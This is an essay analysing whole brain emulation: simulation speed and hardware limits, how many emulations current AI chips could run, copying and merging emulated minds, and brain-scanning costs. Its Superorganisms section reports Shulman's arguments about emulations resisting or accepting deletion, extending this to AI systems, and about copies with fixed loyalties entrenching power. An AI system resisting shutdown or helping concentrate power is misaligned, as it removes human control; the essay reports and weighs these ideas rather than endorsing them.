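Researchers have mostly used better computers to simulate larger networks, not to run them faster. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, an early IBM model with 8 million neurons ran at a tenth of real-time speed. The Digital Brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the IBM model and runs about seven times slower than it did. The largest network in the survey to run faster than real time is a cat-scale cerebellum with a billion neurons, which took 0.78 seconds to simulate each second of brain time.

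The human-scale models match a brain's size but don't reproduce the contents of anyone's brain. Lu's team based the Digital Brain on scans of one of its own members, but the scans only show blocks of tissue three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The software draws the individual connections at random to fit the averages. The resulting activity correlated at 0.93 with scans of the same person's brain at rest. But a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each matched about as well, so a good fit to a scan is very weak evidence about the wiring. In the terms used earlier, these models are simulations, not emulations. The physicist Thomas Nowotny, whom Tangermann quotes, also distinguishes simulations "of the size of a brain" from simulations of the brain.

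Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs. CerebroSim can discard its synapses and regenerate each one from a random seed when a spike has to cross it. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. The method works only if the connections are random and never change. An emulation would have to store the person's actual synapses and change them as the person learned.

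### One tick after another

Each time step of the emulation starts from the results of the one before, so a computer has to calculate the steps in order. More chips can divide up the work within a step, but they can't be used to calculate later steps until the earlier ones are finished.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner et al., 2026) divides the simulation cycle into four phases. First, each processor updates its own neurons and records which fired. Second, it packs those spikes into a list. Third, it exchanges lists with the other processors. Fourth, it looks up the synapses that the incoming spikes reach and adds the spikes' effects to the receiving neurons.

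Each tick covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so the machine must complete the cycle within 100 microseconds to run at human speed, or within 100/N microseconds to run at N times human speed.

djbinder applies this to the 20,000-chip machine. Each chip holds 86 billion ÷ 20,000 = 4.3 million neurons, and each five-compartment neuron needs about 345 operations per tick, which makes 1.48 billion operations. At the H100's half-precision rate of about 130 trillion per second, they take 11 microseconds. Five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per tick, so about 9 are left for synapses and communication. Ten times human speed allows only 10, which is too short even for the neurons.

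The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed. If the chips reached only 30% of that speed, simulating the neurons alone would take 38 microseconds per tick, and the emulation could not run faster than 2.6 times human speed.

Memory speed is a tighter limit, and djbinder's speed calculation leaves it out. In the central case, about 97 trillion synapses remain after pruning. If neurons fire once a second, one synapse in 10,000 receives a spike during each tick, or about 490,000 per chip. At 64 bytes per synapse, each chip has to move 31 megabytes per tick. An H100 could do that in 10 microseconds at its rated memory speed, but at the 10–30% of that speed that djbinder expects for scattered reads, the transfer would take 35 to 104 microseconds. This limits the emulation to one to three times human speed. If neurons fire three times a second, it would run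 at human speed at best.

Simulating learning could slow the emulation further. If every synapse's calcium level needs updating 100 times a second, reading and writing one two-byte number for each would use about two-thirds of the machine's rated memory speed even when the emulation runs at human speed. Learning rules that act only when a spike arrives would avoid most of this traffic, but nobody knows whether they are accurate enough.

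Existing software is much further from djbinder's figure. In the macaque simulation, each GPU handled about 130,000 simple neurons and 760 million synapses at a fifteenth of real time. Each chip in djbinder's machine would have to handle 33 times as many neurons, in more detail, and over six times as many synapses, while running 75 times faster. The macaque simulation used older V100 chips, but an H100 reads memory only three or four times faster, so most of the improvement would have to come from software.

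### What more chips would buy

The machine could run faster with more chips, because each chip would hold fewer neurons and synapses and finish its share of the work in each tick sooner. But messages wouldn't travel between chips any faster, and they may take longer in a larger machine.

Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a message to make a single hop on LineShine's network. The table below uses this measurement to estimate the effect of adding chips. The optimistic column assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed and that communication takes only one hop. The cautious column assumes that chips reach 30% of their rated memory speed and that communication takes five microseconds per tick, about as long as four or five hops. Both columns assume one spike per second and that chips wait for messages before starting the next tick. Neither includes continuous calcium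 updates.

| H100-equivalents | Optimistic speed multiple | Cautious speed multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 40,000 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 8 |
| 200,000 | 45 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 18 |
| Unlimited | 93 | 20 |

Doubling the machine from 20,000 chips nearly doubles the speed, but using fifty times as many chips makes it only seven to ten times faster. djbinder's conclusion that ten times human speed is unlikely therefore applies to a machine of 20,000 chips. A sufficiently rich owner could probably exceed that speed by using more chips, but each hour the emulated person experiences would cost more as the speed rose.

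CerebroSim shows the same pattern on a real machine. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster. A half-brain model also sped up almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 9,216 nodes. Doubling that number made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while messages were in transit.

Engineers have some ways to raise this limit. Real spikes take time to travel along a nerve fibre, so a spike may not be due at its destination until many time steps after it is sent. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that processors can work independently for as long as the shortest of these delays. In CerebroSim, the average message has 76 time steps to arrive, and the software sends the less urgent ones early, while the chips are still calculating. If every spike between chips had at least one millisecond of brain time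 to arrive, a network delay of five microseconds would permit speeds of up to 200 times human. That would be difficult to arrange, because some messages in CerebroSim are due at the very next step, and dividing a brain among thousands of chips will always separate some neurons that are close together.

Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) also point out in *CORTEX* that models with heavy computation per neuron are easier to spread across many processors than simple ones, because the processors spend less of their time waiting for messages. The five-compartment emulation would benefit from this, but only because it requires more computation.

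Another option is to lengthen the time step. When Lu and colleagues compared time steps of one millisecond and one microsecond, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% after a second of brain time, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. They considered this error acceptable for fitting brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but an emulated person would have to run accurately for months.

### Small networks that outrun biology

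Chips designed differently from GPUs have reached higher speeds. The usual test is a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 threshold neurons and 300 million synapses. A single consumer GPU runs this model at 3.7 times biological speed. neuroAIx runs it at 20 times biological speed on 35 boards of FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. neuroAIx has dedicated hardware for directing spikes to their targets, but changing the neuron model often means redesigning the circuits.

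Schöfmann's team set the current record of 22.7 times with four Graphcore IPUs, which are chips made for machine learning. Each of an IPU's many cores has its own small, fast memory, so it can look up a synapse almost immediately instead of waiting for a separate memory chip. The team also grouped the cores so that each one receives spikes only from neurons whose connections it holds. They can change the neuron model in seconds by recompiling some code.

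This removes the memory bottleneck that slows GPUs, but the test network is tiny. A human brain has about 570,000 times as many synapses, so storing them in the same way would take around 2.3 million IPUs. Communication already limits the speed at the small scale. Going from four IPUs to eight reduced the speed multiple from 22.7 to at most 15.6. Each tick simulates 0.1 milliseconds, so computing one took 4.4 microseconds on four chips and at least 6.4 on eight. A brain spread over millions of chips would be unlikely to run faster.

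Analogue chips don't use ticks. On BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, the voltage in an electronic circuit changes according to much the same equations as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The circuit's physics produces each new state, so nothing has to calculate it. The circuits are smaller and faster than cells, and their designers chose to run them at about a thousand times the speed of biological neurons.

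However, each BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 131,072 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the one-millimetre test network would need over 2,000 chips, and by the same count a human brain would need 1.3 billion. Spikes would have to travel between those chips in a thousandth of the time they have in a brain. The chip also limits how many inputs a neuron can have, and its neurons can follow only the equations built into its circuits. If an accurate emulation turned out to need another chemical process, engineers could add it in software on a GPU but might need new chips for an analogue machine.

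### Hanson's case for a thousand times human speed

The best-known argument for much faster emulations is in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". Hanson starts from the fact that neurons take milliseconds to respond, while electronic components switch millions of times faster. A brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once, and work of that kind is easy to divide among more processors. Doubling an em's hardware would therefore roughly double its speed. The cost of running the em would rise in proportion, so each subjective hour would cost about the same. Hanson expects this to hold up to around a million times human speed and imagines a typical em running at about a thousand times human speed.

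The argument holds over part of the range. In the table above, cost rises almost in proportion to speed at first, and power should too, since a faster brain sends the same spikes in less time. Schöfmann's IPUs use 13 billionths of a joule to deliver one spike to one synapse. At one spike per second, a brain's 170 trillion synapses would draw 2.2 megawatts at human speed and 2.2 gigawatts at a thousand times human speed, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The energy per subjective hour is the same at both speeds, but few people could afford the faster version until chips became far more efficient.

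Hanson's proportionality fails when sending messages takes longer than computing the neurons, which on current networks happens well below a thousand times human speed. Switches and software cause part of the delay and could improve, but the rest depends on distance. At a million times human speed, a time step lasts a tenth of a nanosecond, during which light travels three centimetres. Spikes between distant parts of a brain can take longer, perhaps ten milliseconds of brain time, but at that speed this is only ten nanoseconds, during which light travels three metres. The whole emulation would have to fit into a space about that size, with memory beside every processor and some way to remove the heat, whereas a data centre with tens of thousands of GPUs is hundreds of metres across.

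So Hanson's speeds depend on much denser and more efficient hardware than anyone has built. Such hardware may well be physically possible, and a technologically mature civilisation might build it, but the first emulations would have to run on whatever hardware existed at the time.

### A fast mind in a slow world

The faster an emulated person ran, the slower everything else would seem to them. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least 56 milliseconds. An ordinary person hardly notices the delay, but someone running a thousand times faster would wait what would feel like nearly a minute for each reply.

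| Event | Clock time | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message from London to New York and back | 56 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
| A colleague's pause before answering | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| A meeting | 1 hour | 5 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Growing neurons in a laboratory | 1 month | 5 months | 8 years | 83 years |

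Running at five times human speed would be awkward but manageable. The emulated person could read the notes of a meeting instead of attending it, and do other work between a colleague's emails. At a thousand times human speed, conversation with biological people would be more like exchanging letters. Fast emulations could talk normally to one another if they ran at similar speeds and close together. At a thousand times human speed, two emulations on computers 100 kilometres apart would experience a delay of about a second before each reply, which is one reason Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities.

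Their tools would also seem slower. An emulated person would wait five subjective minutes for a one-minute computer program when running at five times human speed, and over 16 hours at a thousand times human speed. Robot bodies would seem slow too, because motors and limbs can move only so fast. Hanson suggests giving fast emulations smaller bodies, whose limbs can change direction more quickly, but this wouldn't make chemical reactions finish or crops ripen any sooner.

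The gain from speed therefore depends on how much of a job is thinking. A mathematician who needed nothing from outside would get almost the full speedup. But consider a research project that takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. At five times human speed, the thinking shrinks from six months to about five weeks, and the project takes a little over seven months. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking takes about four hours, but the project still takes just over six months.

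## What would copying an emulated person give?

Copying an emulated person would let an employer train one expert and put many copies to work, but each working copy would need its own machine. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people. The copies would also learn separately, and nobody knows how to combine what two of them have learned.

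### Duplicating, running and restoring

"Copying" can mean duplicating the file, running another instance, or restoring an earlier saved state, and the costs are very different.

Duplicating an emulation means writing its file to another set of disks. The file holds the state of every synapse, about 2 petabytes in the central estimate and 5.4 petabytes at full precision without pruning. At 100 gigabits a second, the smaller file would take 44 hours to transfer and the larger one five days. Inside a data centre, the transfer would take less than two seconds if thousands of chips each sent their 80 gigabytes to a partner at the same time, at 400 gigabits a second. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 2-petabyte person costs $40,000 a month, as much as running that person for one hour.

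Each additional copy needs another 20,000 H100s for as long as it runs, including while it sleeps. AI companies avoid much of this extra hardware because many conversations can use the same weights in memory without changing them. Emulated people's synapses change as they learn, so each copy needs its own full set. Two copies that had just separated might share the synapses that neither had changed yet, but the chips would then have to do twice as much work at each time step.

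Restoring an emulated person means loading an earlier saved state in place of the current one, on the same chips. The person loses everything that happened since the save. To make a save, an operator would pause the emulation between two ticks and write out its state. The person would not notice the gap. But saving the whole file every hour and keeping each save for a month would cost as much as running the person, unless the software stored only the synapses that had changed.

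### How many copies the world's chips could run

According to projections based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of AI progress, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Together, these chips could run 2,000 emulated people in 2026 and 5,000 in 2027. One per cent of them, already a generous share, could run 20 people in 2026 and 50 in 2027.

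Newer estimates of the stock are broadly similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *Data Insights* that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock was 17.1 million at the end of 2025 and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 44 million by the end of 2026 and 116 million by the end of 2027.

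Satariano, Mozur and colleagues gave a lower estimate in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. They reported in August 2026 that data centres held about 20 million AI chips and that the number was doubling every nine months. This implies 27 million at the end of 2026 and 69 million at the end of 2027. If these are physical chips, the figures are too low in H100-equivalents, because newer chips are more powerful. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

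Together, these estimates imply that the world's chips could run 1,350 to 2,200 emulations at the end of 2026, and 3,400 to 5,800 a year later. The number of chips each emulation needs is much less certain than the number of chips in the world.

| What one emulation needs | H100-equivalents | All chips, end of 2026 | All chips, end of 2027 | 1% of chips, end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
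| Aggressive pruning | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Central estimate | 20,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| No pruning | 44,000 | 900 | 2,300 | 23 |
| No pruning, learning variables at full precision | 55,000 | 730 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Neurons with 500 compartments | 230,000 | 170 | 430 | 4 |

An H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit because Epoch AI converts chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, whereas memory determines how many chips most of these emulations need. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100 because it does arithmetic at the same speed, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The true capacity for emulations may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows. As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second from memory, as much as about 23 million H100s. Counting chips when they ship could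 also overstate capacity, since some are not yet installed or have already worn out.

No single owner has close to the whole stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 250 emulations if Google did nothing else with them. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, enough for 85. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. It could run 35 emulations at a capital cost of $1 billion each.

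These counts assume present hardware, and chips will have improved by the time there is an emulation to run on them. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one becomes possible. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. At $1 billion per emulation, today's chips would be at the bottom of that range. If neuroscience or scanning takes longest, computers have more time to get cheaper, and a million dollars might run hundreds of emulations from the start. Some runs of the model gave billions, though Sandberg questioned how much weight such extreme results deserve. He added that if scanning is the bottleneck, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

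### One expert, many workers

Copying would save the most on training. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation through a 2,000-hour course would cost $80 million. Training 1,000 emulations separately would cost $80 billion. If an employer instead trained one emulation and then copied it 999 times, the training would cost $80,000 per worker, the same as two hours' running time.

An employer who can copy anyone will also want to copy the best person available. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine a worker who is 0.1% more effective than the next best and willing to be copied without limit. Every employer in the field might choose that worker, who could end up with millions of times as many copies as the runner-up. The example assumes that employers can measure such a small difference, which is impossible in most jobs, and that hardware is plentiful. If the world had only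 enough hardware for 2,000 emulations, nobody could have more than 2,000 running copies.

Hanson's 1994 essay imagined copies of one upload filling much of a profession such as contract law. In his book *The Age of Em*, most of the emulated population descends from fewer than a thousand original humans, and the copies of each original form a clan. Competition between emulations drives down pay. Shulman (2010) explains how this happens in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by running another copy. The extra workers push wages down and hardware rents up until emulations earn just enough to keep running.

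Biological humans could not live on such wages. In Hanson's scenario, some of them live on income from investments in upload companies. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of the book, considers this too optimistic, because uploads that capable should find a way to take that income too. So copying could produce enormous numbers of a few emulated people without benefiting the rest of humanity.

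None of this can begin until an emulation's work is worth more than its hardware costs. An emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much as a lawyer who charges $200 an hour. One that thinks three times faster on the same machine would cost about 70 times as much as the lawyer for the same work. Sandberg suggested that emulations would start to compete with ordinary workers when each cost about a million dollars to run, a thousandth of the capital cost estimated above.

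Copies can also be temporary. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the state in which it worked best, for example when it was rested and interested in the task. Whenever a short job came up, the operator would start a copy from that state and delete it when the job was finished. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background, and the operator would then save it and start further copies from the new state. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations.

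An operator could get more work from an emulated person without extra chips by running copies one after another. A person who works eight hours a day produces nothing for the other 16, though the machine keeps running. If the operator restored a saved, rested state whenever the person tired, the same machine could produce nearly 24 hours of work a day, or nearly three times as much. But the worker would never remember the previous day's work, which rules out most jobs in which experience builds up.

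Shulman expects larger gains from experimenting with training methods. He imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best performers as templates for the next round and deleting the others. Researchers could also alter the software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. On present hardware, even a few thousand simultaneous copies would occupy every AI chip in the world. A researcher could instead run the trials one at a time on a single machine, restoring the same starting state before each. A thousand one-hour lessons would take six weeks and cost $40 million.

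### Superorganisms

Copies can be deleted freely only if they consent or have no choice. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion, and Shulman argues that competition would favour emulations that didn't mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Some people might already accept such an arrangement. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. As Shulman partly concedes, the survey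 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it asked about a person's successor, whereas members of a superorganism would often die for a copy that shared only their past. He also thinks a soldier willing to die for a country might accept deletion for its sake, whatever the soldier believed about identity.

A superorganism could keep its values stable as well as its skills. Its managers would test one saved state exhaustively, including in staged situations, then run only copies of that state and replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. The superorganism's members could also agree not to flood the market with copies of themselves. This would let the superorganism profit from costly improvements without patents and spend the profit on more experiments.

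Shulman also saw dangers in this. A government could staff its army and police with copies that never changed their minds, and use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. A society of superorganisms might also accept a nuclear war that killed 90% of its members, since it could replace them afterwards. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated the paper as further support for a prediction he had disputed, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

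Shulman's largest scenarios, in which one saved state is copied billions of times, need far more hardware than exists. A billion emulations would take 20 trillion H100s, 200,000 times the projected stock at the end of 2027. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he applied his argument to intelligent software in general, not only emulated humans. An AI system that had no wish to survive would not need persuading to accept deletion.

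### Copies learn separately

If the software always gave the same result for the same input, two copies of a person would stay identical as long as their inputs matched, and the second would add nothing to the first one's work. Useful copies have to do different things, so their synapses change in different ways and they become less alike.

AI developers get round this by training centrally. During a training run, many groups of chips hold the same weights. Each group uses its own share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the software averages these changes and applies the result to every group. Instances don't usually learn from one another while they're running, but when training ends, the developer sends the new weights to all of them.

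Nobody knows how to combine what separate copies of an emulated brain have learned. Suppose 1,000 copies of an engineer spend a year on different projects. Their employer could duplicate the most successful one and delete the rest, but that would lose 999 years of experience. Adding together the changes at each synapse might work for copies that had been apart for a few minutes. After a year, different experiences would have altered many of the same synapses, and each copy would have grown connections that the others lacked. A synapse's effect depends on the synapses around it, so two changes that are useful separately may be useless together. Engineers can sometimes average the weights of artificial networks that started out identical, which gives some hope for merging copies that have been apart only briefly.

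Without a way to merge, the copies would have to explain things to one another as people do now. If each engineer wrote a report on the year that took an hour to read, each would need about half a working year to read the others' reports.

### Proposals for merging emulated minds

Sotala and Valpola suggest connecting minds while they run, much as the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, joins the two halves of the brain. Cutting the corpus callosum can leave a patient with two separate streams of attention. Sotala and Valpola argue that joining two brains would do the reverse, and would probably take at least millions of connections. The implant they cite for controlling a robotic hand had 96 electrodes.

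Adding connections between two emulations would be a software change and would require only modest bandwidth. If 250 million fibres each carried one spike a second, and each spike took four bytes to address, the link would carry one gigabyte a second. The two emulations would have to run at the same speed, on hardware that is close together.

Interpreting the signals would be harder. Each area of the cortex learns from experience how to interpret signals from other areas, so new connections would be of little use at first. Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for a brain joined to an artificial extension. Copies of the same person might learn faster because most of their wiring would still match, but nobody can test that yet.

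Connecting two brains directly would also leave them with a single stream of conscious attention. The employer would have one worker with two people's knowledge, running on twice the hardware. If someone later cut the connections, each person would keep anything they had learned while joined but lose access to the rest of what the other knew.

Sotala and Valpola propose keeping several streams of thought going with an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex in which several patterns of activity could run side by side and use the same synapses. The software would have to combine the synaptic changes that each stream produced, which is the same problem that prevents copies from pooling their experience. As evidence that a brain would accept such an extension, they cite experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, and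 the area developed visual representations. The experiments suggest that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways, but they don't show how to combine two adults' memories. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they leave out most of the practical details and that nobody knows what kind of merging would leave a person sane.

People might refuse to merge even if it worked, since it could expose all their memories, including secrets that others had told them. An enemy could also create a flawed mind to sabotage whichever group it joined. Copies of one person would have fewer secrets from each other, but also less to gain from merging, because they would already know most of the same things.

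### Shared blind spots

Copies of one person would be poor checks on one another. Suppose someone is right about a certain kind of question 60% of the time. If 1,001 people of that ability judge independently, the majority will almost always be right. But if 1,001 copies of one such person all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, as often as a single copy.

Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. When a group averages its members' estimates of a quantity, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. For N equally good judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, that number is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

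| Correlation between errors | Independent judges that 1,000 copies are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Nobody can measure this correlation for emulated copies, because none exist. It would probably fall as the copies had different experiences, but they would start with the same memories, education and habits of thought. If the correlation were 0.5 between copies and 0.1 between unrelated experts, ten unrelated experts would be worth about five independent judges, while a thousand copies would be worth about two.

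Copies could still catch one another's slips, such as a misread number, because their attention is unlikely to lapse at the same point. They would be much worse at noticing a false belief that the original had held since university. Instances of one AI model have the same weakness, so it would not put emulations at a disadvantage to them.

Using several originals would help. Shulman proposes that groups of emulations that distrust each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from every group, and each member would have a separate way to raise the alarm. Operators would regularly reset the inspectors to earlier saved states so that no government could use what they had seen to plan an attack. A team drawn from five groups would need 100,000 H100s.

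## What must be measured to emulate a person, and how much of it has been done?

Every copy of an emulated person would start from one scan of that person's brain, and nobody has made such a scan. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Besides a complete map, modellers would need the rules for when neurons fire, which neuroscientists understand fairly well, and the rules for how neurons change with learning, which they mostly don't. Biologists have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but they still can't emulate the worm.

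### Slicing and swelling

Tracing a neuron's thinnest branches and finding its synapses requires a microscope that can resolve details about 15 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope blurs together details less than a few hundred nanometres apart.

Electron microscopes avoid this limit because electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light. Technicians prepare a brain for imaging by setting the preserved tissue in resin and cutting it into sections about 30 nanometres thick.

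In expansion microscopy, technicians enlarge the tissue instead. They soak it in a gel that binds to its molecules, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart, until the tissue is about 20 times its original width. Two points that were 15 nanometres apart are then 300 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them. But the microscope has to cover 8,000 times the tissue's original volume.

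The two methods also collect different information. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse, but many of the receptor proteins that determine how it behaves look the same in the images. In expanded tissue, technicians can label specific proteins with fluorescent antibodies, four to six at a time. Repeatedly washing and restaining the tissue raises the total to about 20, but everything must be imaged again in each round.

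Both methods destroy the brain, and no known method could record a living one in enough detail. Light scatters in tissue, so the best microscopes can resolve single cells only down to about a millimetre below the surface. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain, but its smallest unit is at best a cube about 100 micrometres wide, which holds over 100,000 synapses. Someone who wanted to be emulated would have to die, and the technicians could not rescan the brain if they later found they had missed something important.

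### What a human scan would cost

The most ambitious public proposal comes from a researcher known as davidad, who defended it in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, Jacob. The human central nervous system occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which becomes 1.9 cubic metres when the tissue is expanded 11-fold in each dimension. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, images about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so one microscope would need six million years. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, excluding staff and research.

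According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. A human brain has about 2,800 times the volume, so scaling up in proportion gives 280,000 microscope-years and more than $500 billion, though buying microscopes in bulk would presumably lower the price of each.

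| Method | Instrument-years for one human brain | Imaging cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscopy, scaled up from the mouse estimate | 280,000 | $560–840 billion |
| Electron microscopy, as estimated in the 2023 discussion | 600,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, davidad's estimate | 6 million | $120 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with the fastest light-sheet microscopes | 19,000 | $3–5 billion |
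| Expansion followed by X-ray imaging | 3,000 | $3 billion |

The two lowest cost estimates in the table depend on combinations that nobody has made work. LICONN, the best expansion method for tracing dense tissue, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would take a million years to image a human brain. Some light-sheet microscopes collect images 56 times faster, but not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. The X-ray estimate assumes a tenfold improvement in speed and 300 beamlines at synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. X-ray imaging is fast because X-rays pass through thick tissue, but it can distinguish very few chemical labels.

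Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times the size of the finished emulation's file. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold. Even then, storing them at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $300–440 million a month, so the software would have to trace the neurons soon after imaging and discard most of the images.

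### Tracing the neurons

Until recently, tracing cost far more than imaging. The tracing software sometimes joins two cells or loses a branch halfway, and people have to find and fix the errors. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, they have fully corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons, spending over three and a half hours on each. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. The Wellcome estimate for the mouse included $7–21 billion for proofreading, at least 23 times the cost of the images.

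Two recent advances could reduce this work. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein barcodes, combinations of proteins that differ from neuron to neuron. Coloured antibodies stick to the proteins, giving each neuron its own colour. If damage interrupts a branch, software can use the colour to match the pieces on either side without human help. The other advance is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research that traces neurons and checks the results. Asimov Press gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours and a human brain about 21 billion, roughly a fourteenth of the time needed to do it manually.

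Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press now expects that combining expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER will bring the cost of a complete mouse map to $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price per neuron, a human map would cost $120 billion. The mouse figure is a projection, and nobody has yet used the three methods together on a whole brain.

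### What the map leaves out

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly a signal passes from one neuron to the next. That depends on the proteins in the cell membranes, which come in many kinds. Some excite a cell and others inhibit it, and they act at different speeds.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and that a cell's shape is enough to identify its type. If so, scientists could measure the proteins once for each type and infer the rest from the map. davidad doubts this because he thinks the brain stores much of what a person remembers in the density of receptors at individual synapses. He gives about a 70% chance that measuring membrane proteins will be a serious obstacle. He proposes washing and restaining the tissue many times, or building tags from several fluorescent molecules so that each protein has a distinctive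 mixture of colours. If synapse size and cell shape do turn out to predict the proteins, scientists could work out the relationship on small samples and scan the rest with fast X-rays.

Modelling the rules that govern when neurons fire looks achievable, given the right measurements. The equations for how a neuron's voltage responds to its inputs have held up in experiments for decades, and the main open question is how many compartments a model of each cell needs. Finding the right settings for each cell is harder. Modellers would like to fit them to recordings of the living brain, but no one has recorded over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even such recordings may not determine the settings, since different settings can produce the same activity.

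For this reason, researchers also switch neurons on one at a time and watch what happens, a method called optogenetics when done with light. In the worm, Randi and colleagues measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often didn't go where the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. This is probably the clearest evidence that an accurate map can lead to wrong predictions. Nobody could do such an experiment across a human brain, so researchers plan to learn how structure predicts function in small animals and apply the result to people.

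### The problem of learning rules

The methods that show a synapse in enough detail kill the tissue, so researchers can't use them to examine the same synapse again three days later and see how it has changed. They can measure the same neurons repeatedly in a dish, and they have equations that describe how synapses there respond to standard patterns of stimulation. No one knows whether those equations hold in a working brain. Lasting changes also depend on which genes are active and which proteins the cell is making, and most of the equations include neither.

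One proposal is to do the experiments in bulk. Laboratories would grow neurons of known types from stem cells, apply a chosen stimulus, wait minutes or days, then fix the neurons and record the state of their molecules. Each neuron gives only one before-and-after result, because recording its state destroys it. The other proposal is to simulate the molecules inside part of a neuron and see what rules emerge. A simulation can show the position of every molecule at every moment, so one simulation might be worth 10 to 100 experiments.

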